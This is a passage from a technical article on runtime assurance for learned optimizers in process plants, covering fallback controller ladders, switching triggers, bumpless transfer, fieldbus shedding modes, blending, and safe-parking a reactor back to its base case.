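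The best comparison for a learned controller on a reactor is still the simulation by Bo and colleagues, in which a supervisor kept the reactor inside the holdable set by correcting individual moves. The supervisor did not hand over control, so the simulation provides little evidence of how well a lower layer would have performed.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Several designs use more than one fallback controller. El-Farra, Mhaskar and Christofides guarantee stability from any state that lies in at least one fallback's stability region, again with a reactor as the example. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes aircraft systems that store several escape manoeuvres and start the last one still available. In Jäger and colleagues' design, the learned controller may continue as long as at least one fallback could recover the robot. With two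 fallbacks, it could stray 0.44 m on average before a switch, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with either fallback alone. But all three violations at the 0.5-second look-ahead occurred with two fallbacks, when the decision module switched to the one with the smaller region during a recovery.

These designs choose among controllers of similar standing. Applying their logic to a plant's ladder, where each layer is simpler than the last and the final one is a person, is an inference and not a published result. Let R_MPC, R_PID and R_man be the sets of states from which each layer can recover the plant. The least restrictive test is

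f(x, a) ∈ R_MPC ∪ R_PID ∪ R_man

If the sets are nested, with the manual set inside the PID set and the PID set inside the MPC set, the optimizer can run up to the edge of the MPC set. Near that edge, MPC is the only layer that can take over, and if it runs on the same server as the optimizer, one fault can disable both. Engineers who want a second fallback should require the next state to lie in the sets of at least two layers that do not share equipment. This reduces the optimizer's operating range.

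If the sets aren't nested, the next layer down may be the wrong one. An example is the reactor at 350 K with 0.52 mol/L of A, slightly above the target.

| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear MPC with the base-case model | Too weak and too slow to hold 350 K |
| Proportional loop, gain 0.5, setpoint left at 350 K | Passes 400 K in a little over a minute |
| The same loop, setpoint changed to 325 K | Cools to the base case within a few minutes |
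| Coolant set to 285 K and left there | Cools to about 308 K and makes almost no product |

Stepping down one layer at a time would try the two controllers that fail to recover the reactor before reaching a fixed coolant setting that does. The middle rows also show that a controller's recoverable set depends on its setpoint. The loop that cannot hold the reactor at 350 K can safely move it to the other setpoint, so a decision module should list the two setpoints as separate fallbacks.

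The recoverable set for manual operation must also allow for the operator's reaction time. If an operator needs 30 seconds to notice the problem and act, the unstable part of the reactor's deviation grows just over fourfold in that time, so a limit of 6.7 K above the target shrinks to about 1.6 K. The DCS could make the same coolant move automatically and keep most of the 6.7 K margin.

For a column that drifts slowly and has valve travel left, all three sets are probably large, and the highest layer that passes the test is the natural choice because it loses the least performance. The calculation matters most for unstable units and for valves close to their limits.

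### Which trigger fires first

Few plants calculate recoverable sets. They use simpler triggers, and these differ in how much warning they give.

| Trigger | When it fires relative to the edge of the recoverable set |
|---|---|
| One-step recoverability test | One interval before the edge, if the model and measurements are right |
| Constraint violation | Before or after, depending on where engineers put the limit |
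| Low model confidence | At no fixed distance; often far inside, sometimes not at all |
| Lost communication or stale data | After a timeout, while the plant may be drifting |
| No feasible action | Anywhere, because the cause may be a conflict between constraints |
| Operator's command | Anywhere, including after some layers have lost the ability to recover the plant |

A constraint trigger on one measurement can work only if its limit is tight enough for the worst values of all the others. For example, a temperature limit of 355 K on the reactor fires 1.7 K before the certified edge at half conversion. At 0.8 mol/L, however, the reactor is already beyond recovery at 352 K, so the same limit fires too late.

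Confidence triggers guard against errors in the model used to compute the recoverable set. The RSimplex design of Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) adds an uncertainty monitor to the usual test, so the system can also switch when the plant no longer behaves as expected. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the learned policy runs only while the state is recoverable after allowing for the model's uncertainty. Otherwise a backup, such as a linear controller, takes over. However, *GURU* (2026), on automation in nuclear engineering, warns that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift away from the training data, which is when an independent check is most useful.

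Communication timeouts have to match the speed of the plant. Suppose the link to the optimizer fails when the reactor is 1 K too hot and the coolant stays at 300 K. The reactor leaves the certified set in about 40 seconds in the linear model and sooner in the full balances. A system that waits for three missed messages at 15-second intervals switches after 45 seconds, which is too late. In the cooling plants, where the agent acted every five minutes, the same delay would hardly matter. Nesti and colleagues' design also lets the system switch when the neural network misses a deadline, since a late command can destabilize a fast system as much as a wrong one.

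Stale data are harder to detect than missing data. A frozen thermometer gives a constant reading, so the recoverability test passes every time. Checking time stamps, or checking whether normal measurement noise is absent, can reveal this fault.

Triggers that fire early also have drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. Plant operators might likewise switch off a decision module if its false alarms take the optimizer offline every week.

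Because triggers give such different amounts of warning, the decision to remove the optimizer should be separate from the choice of its replacement. Any trigger can start the step-down, but the replacement should be a layer whose recoverable set contains the plant's present state. That may not be the next layer down. The operator's off switch should work the same way, removing the optimizer at once and then starting a layer that can recover the plant.

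### Returning without chattering

The simplest rule returns control to the optimizer as soon as the test succeeds again. Near the boundary between passing and failing the test, this can cause chattering, in which control switches back and forth rapidly. Chattering wears out valves, and alternating between two controllers can destabilize a plant that either one would stabilize alone.

The usual way to prevent repeated switching is to set a stricter condition for returning to the advanced controller, called the reverse switching condition. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) switch away from the advanced controller when the margin to the edge is smaller than the worst-case change in one interval, and return only when the margin exceeds the worst-case change over m intervals. For the reactor with a one-second interval and m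 = 5, the fallback would take over at 355.7 K and hand back below 352.6 K, so at least five seconds would pass before another switch. Phan and colleagues also simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control to it only if it would not trigger a switch in that time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), which describes a robot design, keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time.

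These conditions prevent rapid switching but do not remove its cause. An optimizer that pushed the reactor towards its limits will probably do so again, a few minutes later instead of a few seconds. In the original Simplex architecture, a person had to re-enable the advanced controller, as Trane's staff did in the chiller trials. Having a person do this is also the safer default for a process plant, where each transfer can upset the product for hours.

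### Faults that defeat the monitor

The guarantee holds only if the baseline controller has been verified. Abdi and colleagues assume this, and also that the decision module is fault-free and that faults do not alter sensor readings. Many PID loops would fail the first assumption because nobody has checked them away from the base case. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace the advance proof, so an MPC or a neural network could serve as the baseline. In designs of this type, the checker verifies a whole sequence of commands before the plant uses it, and falls back on a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. A slow plant has plenty of time for these checks, but they still rely on a model of the plant.

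Sensors are the more serious problem, because the decision module and the fallback often read the same ones. If the reactor's only thermometer sticks at 350 K, the module and the PID loop both calculate a deviation near zero. The PID loop then holds the coolant steady, so the reactor is in effect running without control at an unstable point. Neither can detect the fault from its own data. The same problem arises if both rely on one calculated estimate of the concentration, which the recoverability test needs.

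Duplicating the equipment helps only against independent failures. *GURU* identifies software faults shared by all identical copies as the main concern in digital control of nuclear plants, and diverse designs as the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or sensing methods. For the reactor, a useful second signal would be the heat removed by the coolant, which is calculated from the coolant's flow and temperature rise and so does not depend on the reactor's thermometer.

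There also has to be a rule for when the monitor itself fails. The F-16 system does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is sensible because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft. In a plant, switching off the monitor would leave the learned optimizer running unchecked, so it is safer to step down to a fallback that does not need the failed sensor, such as the fixed 285 K coolant setting.

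### Recoverable sets for large plants

Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to certify one fallback for a robot with two state variables and one changing parameter. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 30 values gives 900 cells for two variables but 5.9 × 10¹⁴ for ten, and a tray column has far more than ten. Nesti and colleagues note that reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach, scales poorly for the same reason.

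Simulating the fallback at run time avoids having to map every state from which it can recover. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which engineers certify only a small set of states in advance. At run time, a computer simulates the fallback from the state that the optimizer's action is predicted to produce. It accepts the action if the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches the certified set within a fixed time. Process plants are well suited to this method because engineers already know the base case and its surroundings, and many plants respond slowly enough for a computer to simulate an hour of behaviour between two decisions.

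The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to errors as the simulated recovery gets longer. A larger certified set shortens the simulation needed to reach it. The optimizer's own training simulator is a poor choice for this test, as it was for a fallback MPC, because the test would share the optimizer's errors.

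## Transferring control without a jolt

Switching controllers can itself disturb the plant. Each controller calculates its output from its own setpoint and memory, so two controllers that read the same instruments usually produce different valve positions. When control passes from one to the other, the valve jumps by the difference. Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by preparing the incoming controller so that its first output equals the signal already at the valve.

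### Presetting a PI loop

The PI law can be written as

u = Kc e + I

where I is the integral term together with the bias. In the earlier example of a policy and a PI loop sharing the column's steam valve, the valve sits at 54% while the loop by itself calculates 40%. If the temperature is one degree below setpoint and the gain is 2% per degree, the 40% consists of 2% proportional action and 38% integral. To make the first output 54%, the control system solves the same equation for the integral term:

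I = 54 − 2 × 1 = 52%

The valve then stays where it is at the transfer, and integral action afterwards opens it by 0.2% per minute while the one-degree error lasts. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, cites this formula from the dictionary of the International Society of Automation. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID instruction that does the calculation automatically. If the loop has no integral action, the instruction adjusts the constant bias instead.

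Presetting a proportional controller's bias to avoid a jump in its output can leave a lasting error. Suppose a proportional loop with a gain of 3 and a setpoint of 350 K takes over the reactor at 351 K, while the optimizer is cooling hard with coolant at 295 K. The preset bias is 295 − 3 × (350 − 351) = 298 K, but holding the reactor at 350 K takes coolant at 300 K. In the linear model, the reactor settles about 0.7 K below its setpoint. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for standard control blocks, describes a setting for how long the bias should take to return to the operator's value.

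An inactive controller can also be kept ready to take over. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, describes a controller with an extra input that carries the actual valve signal, and the integral term continually adjusts to match it. The same back-calculation prevents windup. Controllers in velocity form need less preparation because they start from the last valve signal. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested such controllers on a system that responds in milliseconds, switching from manual to PI and then to a more elaborate controller and back. The signal stayed smooth even when the switch came during a transient.

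### Starting an MPC

An MPC has more internal state to prepare before it takes control. MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* simulates an MPC that controls a small plant for 90 time units, hands over to an operator for another 90, and then takes the plant back. While the operator is in charge, the MPC receives the actual plant input at every step and keeps updating its estimate of the plant's state, and the return is smooth. Without that signal, the inactive MPC keeps raising its calculated input until it reaches the limit, its estimate becomes inaccurate, and the plant receives a large jolt at the return. In *Steady-state bumpless transfer MPC using external feedback of manipulated variables*, Wibowo and Saad found that the same feedback gave better estimates and an effective bumpless transfer on a laboratory gas plant. Keeping an MPC ready in this way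 takes little computing, since it can stop optimizing and run only its estimator.

After the switch, MPC needs a record of the optimizer's past moves to predict the output correctly. In the step-response model from the first section, a unit step eventually raises the output by 5. If the optimizer raised the input by one unit ten minutes before the switch, the output will have risen by 1.86 at the switch and will rise by another 3.14 afterward. An MPC that has this move on record includes the remaining rise in its predictions. Without the record, bias correction treats the 1.86 as a constant disturbance, so the predictions stay flat while the real output climbs by 2.31 over the next twenty minutes.

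This response takes about 80 minutes to finish, so an MPC that has just restarted needs about 80 minutes of past moves. Engineers can load them from the plant's stored data instead of waiting. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) does something similar for a fluid flow, using recent signals to set a simpler controller's internal state before it replaces a more complex one.

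The MPC should also recalculate its bias correction at the switch instead of reusing the value from its last run. Its targets should start at the present inputs and outputs. If the plant has settled, making no move then keeps every term in the MPC's objective function at zero, so its first move is zero. If the plant is still responding to the optimizer's last moves, the MPC will correctly move at once.

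Limits need to be handled separately, because the optimizer may have taken the plant outside the range that the MPC permits. Suppose the MPC's minimum column pressure is 0.3 bar above the present pressure. If that limit applies immediately, the MPC either finds no feasible plan or makes the largest move it can. Engineers can instead set the limit at the present pressure and raise it by 0.01 bar per minute, which restores it in half an hour. They can also restrict the size of each move at first, then allow larger moves as the MPC's predictions prove accurate. Limits that protect equipment should stay in force throughout.

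### The setpoint after the switch

Presetting the integral term prevents a jump at the transfer, but the setpoint determines where the loop takes the plant next. McMillan's article answers a question from Brian Hrankowsky, a consulting engineer who had met two meanings of "bumpless" in his plants. In about 99% of cases, the setpoint followed the measurement while the loop was in manual (setpoint tracking), so the loop started with no error. In the other 1%, the loop kept its old setpoint, and integral action moved the valve from its current position to bring the measurement to that setpoint. McMillan thinks the transfer should be smooth either way, and that engineers should choose whether to use setpoint tracking based on the process and its operators.

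Either choice can cause trouble after a learned optimizer has been in control. Suppose the optimizer has been setting the column's cooling water valve directly, the valve is 95% open, and the pressure is 0.5 bar below the base-case setpoint.

- With tracking, the loop adopts the low pressure as its target. Nothing moves, but the loop is now responsible for an unusual pressure with only 5% of valve travel left, and it will lose that pressure on a warm afternoon.
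- Without tracking, the first output is still 95%. With a gain of 100% per bar and an integral time of five minutes, integral action then starts closing the valve by 10% of its travel per minute, and the column heads for the base case without anyone having planned the route.

It is usually safer to have the setpoint track the measured value at the switch, check whether the loop can hold that target, and then move the setpoint deliberately, as "Ramping the plant back to a familiar base case" describes. Rosemount's blocks can limit how fast a setpoint changes in automatic mode. A rate setting of zero removes the limit, although an operator might expect it to freeze the setpoint.

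### Smooth transfers that fail

A transfer can be smooth even when the new controller cannot stabilize the plant. In the reactor example, the proportional loop with a gain of 0.5 cannot hold the temperature at 350 K. But if that loop takes over at 350 K with the coolant at 300.0 K and the concentration at 0.52 mol/L, its first output is 300.0 K, so the transfer is bumpless. After one second, the reactor is 0.07 K hotter and the coolant signal has moved by less than 0.04 K. After ten seconds, the reactor is 0.8 K too hot and heading for a runaway.

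Presetting can even turn a successful fallback into a failed one. With its setpoint changed to 325 K, the same loop brought the reactor safely to the base case in the previous section. Its first output was 300.3 + 0.5 × (325 − 350) = 287.8 K, a sudden drop of 12 K in coolant temperature, and this drop stopped the runaway. A bumpless transfer would remove the drop by raising the bias to 312.5 K:

Tc = 312.5 + 0.5 (325 − T) = 300 + 0.5 (350 − T)

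The right-hand side is the loop that fails at 350 K. Integral action would cool the reactor, but only gradually. For an unstable plant, engineers should therefore decide whether each fallback's first move is an unwanted jolt or a correction the plant needs, and turn off presetting for the fallbacks whose first move is needed.

### When the supervisory computer stops responding

Many step-downs happen without an operator, because the computer that runs the optimizer crashes or loses its connection. The control block that received its values then changes mode by itself. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010), a manual for blocks of the same fieldbus type as Rosemount's, describes these modes:

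| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Remote output | Not used; keeps its last value | Supervisory computer |
| Remote cascade | Supervisory computer | PID calculation |
| Cascade | Another control block | PID calculation |
| Automatic | Operator | PID calculation |
| Manual | Not used | Operator |

A learned optimizer writes setpoints to a control block in remote cascade mode, or valve positions to a block in remote output mode. If no new value arrives within a set time, or a value is marked as bad, the block leaves the remote mode, which engineers call shedding. The engineer chooses in advance whether it sheds to the next permitted mode, to automatic, to manual, or to the mode it was in before. Each choice can be set with or without an automatic return, which makes eight options.

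In Rosemount's troubleshooting guide, a controller in remote cascade mode falls back to automatic, and one in remote output mode falls back to manual. An optimizer that writes valve positions may therefore leave the plant in manual control within seconds of a network fault. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* lets engineers choose whether the output then holds its last good value or goes to a preset safe value. For the reactor at 350 K, the safe value could be the fixed 285 K coolant setting from the previous section.

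Cascades make the choice harder. Suppose the optimizer has been writing the setpoint of the reflux flow loop, which normally comes from a temperature controller. While the flow loop is in remote cascade, the temperature controller is suspended and its output only follows the flow loop's setpoint. If the flow loop sheds to automatic, it holds the last reflux flow and the temperature controller stays suspended, so nothing controls the temperature. If it sheds to the next permitted mode and the engineers have permitted cascade, the temperature controller takes over again once the two blocks have matched their signals. Yokogawa's *YVP110 User Manual*, for a valve positioner, confirms that this option depends on the list of permitted modes, which is easy to overlook.

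The timeout needs the same attention. Endress+Hauser's blocks use one timeout for the whole device, so a fast reactor loop and a slow level loop in the same device share it. Rosemount recommends a longer timeout when blocks shed too often. A longer timeout is harmless for the level loop, but the reactor can leave its certified set in 40 seconds.

One failed link can affect many loops. According to ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified*, an MPC on an external server normally exchanges all its measurements and outputs with the DCS through a standard data interface, along with a "heartbeat" signal that shows the MPC is running. If an optimizer writes 20 setpoints this way and the link fails, all 20 blocks time out almost together. Each loop may transfer smoothly, but the loops are no longer coordinated, and different shed options may leave some in automatic and others in manual.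 An operator who needs a minute per loop takes 20 minutes to check them all.

The modes also contain no step for linear MPC, because the block handles an MPC like any other supervisory computer. To take over from the optimizer, the MPC must start writing to the same inputs before the timeout expires, over a working connection. Otherwise the plant drops straight to its PID loops.

Automatic return can cause chattering when a connection keeps failing and recovering. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* explains that the options without return keep the block out of the remote modes after the fault clears. Before a return, the supervisory computer can read the block's present value and start from it. This does little for a policy that calculates its output only from the latest measurements, because it has no integral term to preset.

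### Blending two controllers

A system can transfer control gradually by lowering the policy's weight w from 1 to 0 in the weighted sum described earlier. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) proposed this as an alternative to the abrupt switch of a Simplex architecture. Its example is a pacemaker whose rate could jump between 65 and 120 beats per minute when it switches between its two controllers.

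The test vehicle was a model car in which a neural network and a conventional image-processing controller each calculated a steering angle. A second learning algorithm chose the speed and the weights for blending the two angles. In ten laps at 0.65 m/s, the car with blended steering left the track three times. At the same speed, the network alone left it eight times in the curves, and the conventional controller ten times. Blending raised the average computing time per steering decision from about 80 to 130 milliseconds.

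These results are better evidence about mixing controllers than about handing over between them. The learned weight on the network stayed between 0.80 and 0.95, so the conventional controller never had more than a fifth of the steering. The conventional controller was also unreliable in curves above 0.35 m/s, so it is a poor model of a verified fallback. Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict the method to systems that can tolerate some violations of their limits.

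A blend can also be unstable when both controllers are stable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives a small example with three state variables, in which each step turns a deviation x into (I − K) x, where I is here the identity matrix. The two gain matrices are

K₁ = [ 1, 0, −10 ; −1, 1, 0 ; 0, 0, 1 ]

K₂ = [ 1, −10, 0 ; 0, 1, 0 ; −1, 0, 1 ]

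Each controller alone removes any deviation within three steps. When their outputs are averaged, the eigenvalues of I − K are 0 and ±2.24, so a deviation can more than double at every step. *System-level, Input-output and New Parameterizations of Stabilizing Controllers, and Their Numerical Computation* (2019) notes that the same can happen with controllers that have internal memory, such as PI loops. Proving that each controller is stable therefore doesn't prove that the mixtures used during the transfer are.

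Gradual blending can also hide a fallback that is too weak. Suppose the optimizer reacts to the reactor's temperature like a proportional gain of 3, and the PID loop has a gain of 0.5. If w is the optimizer's weight, the blended gain is 0.5 (1 − w) + 3w, which falls below the 1.14 needed for stability when w drops below 0.26. If w fades evenly from 1 to 0 over ten minutes, the reactor stays stable for more than seven minutes, then becomes unstable when the transfer looks almost complete. The system should be able to reverse the blend, and operators should watch the last quarter of the transfer most closely.

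Blending is unsuitable when the optimizer is at fault, because the faulty signal would keep affecting the plant until the blend ends. A PI loop rarely needs blending, since presetting the integral term removes both the jump and the optimizer's influence at once. For a fallback without integral action, the control system can record the difference between the two outputs at the switch, add it to the fallback's output and gradually reduce it to zero. Only the fallback then reacts to the measurements, and in a linear loop this shrinking offset cannot destabilize a fallback that is stable by itself.

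## Ramping the plant back to a familiar base case

After the transfer, a simpler layer controls the plant, but the plant is still at the optimizer's last operating point. Operators can hold it there, move it to the base case, or shut it down. The choice depends mostly on which operating points the new layer can hold.

| Can the layer hold the present point? | Can it hold the points along a route to the base case? | Sensible choice |
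|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hold, then ramp at a convenient time |
| Yes | No | Hold until a better controller is available |
| No | Yes, once the plant has left the present point | Leave at once |
| No | No | Make a fixed safe move, or shut down |

A column that is under control at noon may run out of cooling by 3 p.m., which would move it from the first row of the table to the third. Shutting down also carries risk, because the restart passes through unusual conditions.

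### Safe-parking

Gandhi and Mhaskar worked out this choice for a related problem, in which a valve or heater fails and the plant cannot stay at its target until someone repairs the failed part. Their method, safe-parking, finds a temporary operating point, the safe-park point, from which the plant can resume normal operation.

The search starts from the position that the failed actuator takes by design, such as fully open for a cooling valve. With that input fixed, engineers set all rates of change to zero and collect every steady state that the remaining inputs can produce within their limits. These are the candidates. A candidate xc qualifies if it meets two conditions:

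- x(t_fault) ∈ Ωc. The plant's state at the moment of failure lies in the stability region of the candidate, calculated for the inputs that still work.
- xc ∈ Ωn. The candidate lies in the stability region of the normal target, calculated for all inputs.

The switching rule uses the normal controller until the fault, then a parking controller that drives the plant to xc, and then the normal controller again after the repair. If the state is outside Ωn when the repair is finished, the parking controller keeps running until the state enters Ωn. This must happen eventually because xc is inside Ωn.

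Several candidates may qualify, so Gandhi and Mhaskar rank them by a cost with three parts:

J = Jtr + Js + Jr

Jtr is the cost of going to the park point, Js the cost of running there, and Jr the cost of returning. Jtr and Jr add up squared deviations and input use over each transition, while Js can include lost revenue or extra work for downstream units. Engineers can calculate Js and Jr in advance, but Jtr depends on where the plant is when the fault occurs. A longer repair justifies giving Js more weight relative to Jr.

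Gandhi and Mhaskar's reactor example has an unstable target at 0.447 kmol/m³ and 393 K. The reactor was still moving toward it, at 0.9975 kmol/m³ and 394 K, when the heating valve failed shut. Of the two candidate points described in an earlier section, the reactor could return from the one at 393 K but not from the one at 396 K. It could also return from a third, at 391 K and 0.81 kmol/m³. Gandhi and Mhaskar compared the two usable points by dividing each transition cost by its duration, so they did not have to guess the repair time.

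| Park point | Estimated cost | Cost in the full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kmol/m³, 393 K | 2,406 | 4,072 |
| 0.81 kmol/m³, 391 K | 1,209 | 1,105 |

The estimate for the 393 K point was about 40% too low, but it ranked the two correctly. However, dividing by duration penalizes a slow transition no more than a quick one with the same average deviation, which is unrealistic for a plant that makes unsaleable product throughout the transition.

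Gandhi (2010), in *A safe-parking framework to handle faults in nonlinear process systems*, applied the method to a simulated polystyrene reactor whose cooling valve had failed fully open. The cost was utilities minus the value of the product, so lower was better. It was −11.27 in normal operation, −9.73 at the best park point and −2.08 at an arbitrary qualifying point. The points next to the best one had costs of −9.69 and −9.66, so choosing a point near the best one was enough. The best point still had a lower cost than the arbitrary one when the simulated plant differed from the model by 10% in one parameter and by less in two others.

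### When the lost part is the optimizer

All the valves still work after the optimizer is lost, so the present operating point and every other point within the input limits remain steady states. This leaves more candidate operating points than a valve failure would. The stability regions shrink, however, because a simpler controller is now running the plant. Gandhi points out that the method works with any controller whose stability region is known. Engineers can therefore use it with a PID loop or a linear MPC once they have calculated that controller's region.

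The return condition is harder to carry over to a learned optimizer. After a valve repair, the plant goes back to a controller with a calculated region of states from which it can reach its target. Usually nobody has calculated that region for a neural network. Operators can avoid the problem by restarting the optimizer at the base case, if its training covered it, or by letting a verified controller bring the plant back first.

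Even a verified controller may not be able to make the trip in one move. For the small reactor, the certified set around 350 K contains the states with V ≤ 47. Its own steady states at lower temperatures give these values:

| Steady state | V, measured from the 350 K point | Inside the certified set? |
|---|---|---|
| 345 K | 4 | Yes |
| 340 K | 15 | Yes |
| 335 K | 35 | Yes |
| 330 K | 65 | No |
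| 325 K (base case) | 111 | No |

By this estimate, the base case is not a safe-park point for a direct return to 350 K. Returning through 335 K works because the reactor is stable without control at every steady state from 325 to 335 K, and the final move to 350 K starts inside the set. But 335 K is a bad place to wait because it needs coolant at 303.2 K, almost exactly the highest coolant temperature at which a cool steady state exists.

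Missing measurements can also lead to a poor choice of park point. In another of Gandhi's reactor simulations, the controller had to estimate part of the reactor's state. The reactor never reached the park point chosen before the estimate had settled, but when the controller waited, the reactor reached its park point and later resumed normal operation. A lower layer that starts its estimator only at the step-down would also have to wait for the estimate to settle, which is a reason to keep the estimator running beforehand.

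### Units that feed each other

A park point that suits one unit can upset the next. Gandhi and Mhaskar, in *A Safe-parking framework for plant-wide fault-tolerant control*, therefore add a third condition. The upstream unit must park at a point where its outflow lets the downstream unit stay at its normal target without exceeding its own input limits.

They simulated two reactors in series, with normal temperatures of 424 and 445 K. A heating coil in the first one failed.

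| Park point for the first reactor | Meets the conditions for a single unit? | Can the second reactor stay at its target? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 kmol/m³, 452.6 K | Yes | No |
| 1.90 kmol/m³, 471.6 K | Yes | Yes |

The usable point is 47 K from the normal temperature, compared with 28 K for the other point, but it is closer to the normal concentration of 1.69 kmol/m³. An operator choosing by temperature alone would have picked the wrong point. In another simulated fault, the first reactor could receive only concentrated feed, and no park point suited the second reactor. Both had to park together, the first at 445.0 K and the second at 437.3 K, and both returned to normal after the repair. In Gandhi's thesis, the second reactor performed better when its controller received information about the first.

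Recycle streams make it harder to tell which units must move. Du, Gandhi and Mhaskar give a search procedure in *Fault Detection and Isolation and Safe-Parking of Networked Systems*. It starts with the faulty unit and checks each unit directly downstream. A unit that can't hold its target joins the parked group, and the search continues from there. When a recycle stream leads back to the group, the procedure treats the whole group as one unit and checks its neighbours again.

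Their example has three reactors and a separator that recycles unreacted feed to the first reactor, which supplies the other two. After a fault in the first reactor's feed, the first two reactors and the separator had to park together, while the third reactor ran normally throughout. The monitoring system took 7.5 minutes to confirm the fault. A step-down should start sooner, because the DCS removes the optimizer itself and doesn't have to detect the change.

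Returning the small reactor to its base case could greatly increase the flow in a recycle. Suppose a separator recycled all its unreacted A. At 50% conversion, the recycle carries one mole of A for each mole of fresh A. At the base case's 12.8%, it carries (1 − 0.128)/0.128 = 6.8 moles. If operators cool the reactor and keep the fresh feed constant, the recycle flow grows towards seven times its old value and may overload the separator. They should cut the fresh feed to about a quarter as the reactor cools, which keeps the total A entering the reactor the same.

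### The reactor's way back

Without the recycle, moving the reactor from 350 to 325 K looks simple because the two ends need almost the same coolant temperature, but the steady states in between need different coolant temperatures.

| Reactor temperature | Steady coolant temperature | Small deviation with constant coolant | Lowest proportional gain that holds the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 300.0 K | Grows at 2.83 per minute | 1.14 |
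| 345 K | 301.6 K | Grows at 2.05 per minute | 0.73 |
| 340 K | 302.8 K | Grows at 1.08 per minute | 0.27 |
| 336 K | 303.2 K | Grows at 0.13 per minute | 0.02 |
| 330 K | 302.4 K | Dies away at 0.64 per minute | None needed |
| 325 K | 300.3 K | Dies away at 1.01 per minute | None needed |

Suppose a proportional feedback loop with a gain of 3 takes over at 350 K, and the DCS lowers its setpoint by 1 K per minute. The coolant first dips by up to half a degree, which starts the reactor cooling. The coolant then warms to about 303 K while the reactor continues to cool, and falls back to about 300 K near the end. The move takes 25 minutes and uses about an eighth of the 30 K coolant range. The reactor runs up to 1 K below its setpoint because the loop has no integral action. An operator who saw the coolant warming during a cooldown might well think that the loop had failed and switch it off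 when it was most needed.

An operator could also move the coolant through the values in the table on a fixed timetable, without feedback. At 1 K per minute, the growth rates add up to 22.7 between 350 and 336 K, so any initial error would grow by a factor of e^22.7, or several billion. At 5 K per minute, the factor is about 90. If a loop with a gain of 0.5 also corrects deviations from the timetable, the factors fall to about 13 and 1.7. With or without this loop, the faster move is safer because the reactor spends less time where the controls can't hold it steady.

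**One step to the base-case value.** The logbook gives 300.3 K as the coolant temperature for the base case, and the coolant is now at 300.0 K. Warming it by 0.3 K in one step is a small change, but it is in the wrong direction and causes a runaway. The reactor behaves as it did when it started one degree too hot, peaking near 430 K within about two minutes and then cooling to the base case at 325 K.

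Cooling by 0.3 K instead takes the reactor down to 324 K with no spike. A thermometer error of a few tenths of a degree could therefore determine whether the reactor spikes or cools, so an open-loop move needs to be large enough that such an error can't change the outcome. With the coolant at 295 K, the reactor cools even if it starts 2 K too hot at half conversion. It settles near 318 K, and the operator can then warm the coolant to 300.3 K.

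Linear MPC can ramp the plant back only by lowering the setpoint of a fast temperature loop, not by setting the coolant directly, because the reactor's own gain changes sign during the ramp.

### Setting the speed

Cooling this reactor is less risky than warming it. The concentration of A rises as the temperature falls, but with a delay, so a reactor that cools quickly contains less A and produces less heat than it would at steady state at the same temperature. Warming it quickly leaves more A in the reactor, which produces more heat.

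Suppose operators have returned the reactor to 325 K, find that the optimizer's fault was trivial, and change the setpoint of the loop with the gain of 3 straight to 350 K. The loop sets the coolant to its maximum temperature, 315 K. The reactor reaches 350 K in about 40 seconds, but it still contains 0.76 mol/L of A instead of 0.5. The loop then switches to the coldest coolant, but this cannot stop the temperature from rising, and the reactor passes 400 K about a minute after the setpoint change. The same loop can hold every steady state between 325 K and 350 K. If its setpoint rises by 5 K per minute, the excess A stays near 0.05 mol/L and the reactor reaches 350 K safely.

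A plant can lose stability during a ramp even when each point along the path is stable, because the ramp moves faster than the slowest part of the plant can follow. Control theorists call this rate-induced loss of stability. Checking the ramp at a series of steady states won't reveal it. An operator can also cause it by reversing a ramp halfway.

A reference governor prevents such errors by sitting between the requested setpoint r and the setpoint v that the loop receives. At each step it calculates

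v_new = v + κ (r − v), with κ between 0 and 1

and picks the largest κ for which a model predicts that the plant would stay within its limits if the setpoint stopped at v_new and never moved again. If no movement is safe, κ is zero and the setpoint waits. Waiting is always allowed, since the previous step has already checked that setpoint. In the example, the governor would let the setpoint rise only as fast as the reactor consumed its extra A. It leaves the loop's tuning alone and can run in the DCS, but its promise is only as good as its model.

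Engineers can also plan the route as a chain of intermediate points, each inside the stability region of the next. The DCS switches to the next point only when the plant has entered that point's region, and if the regions overlap properly, a delay at one point does no harm. Engineers must calculate the regions for the controller that will make the move, using its actual gains.

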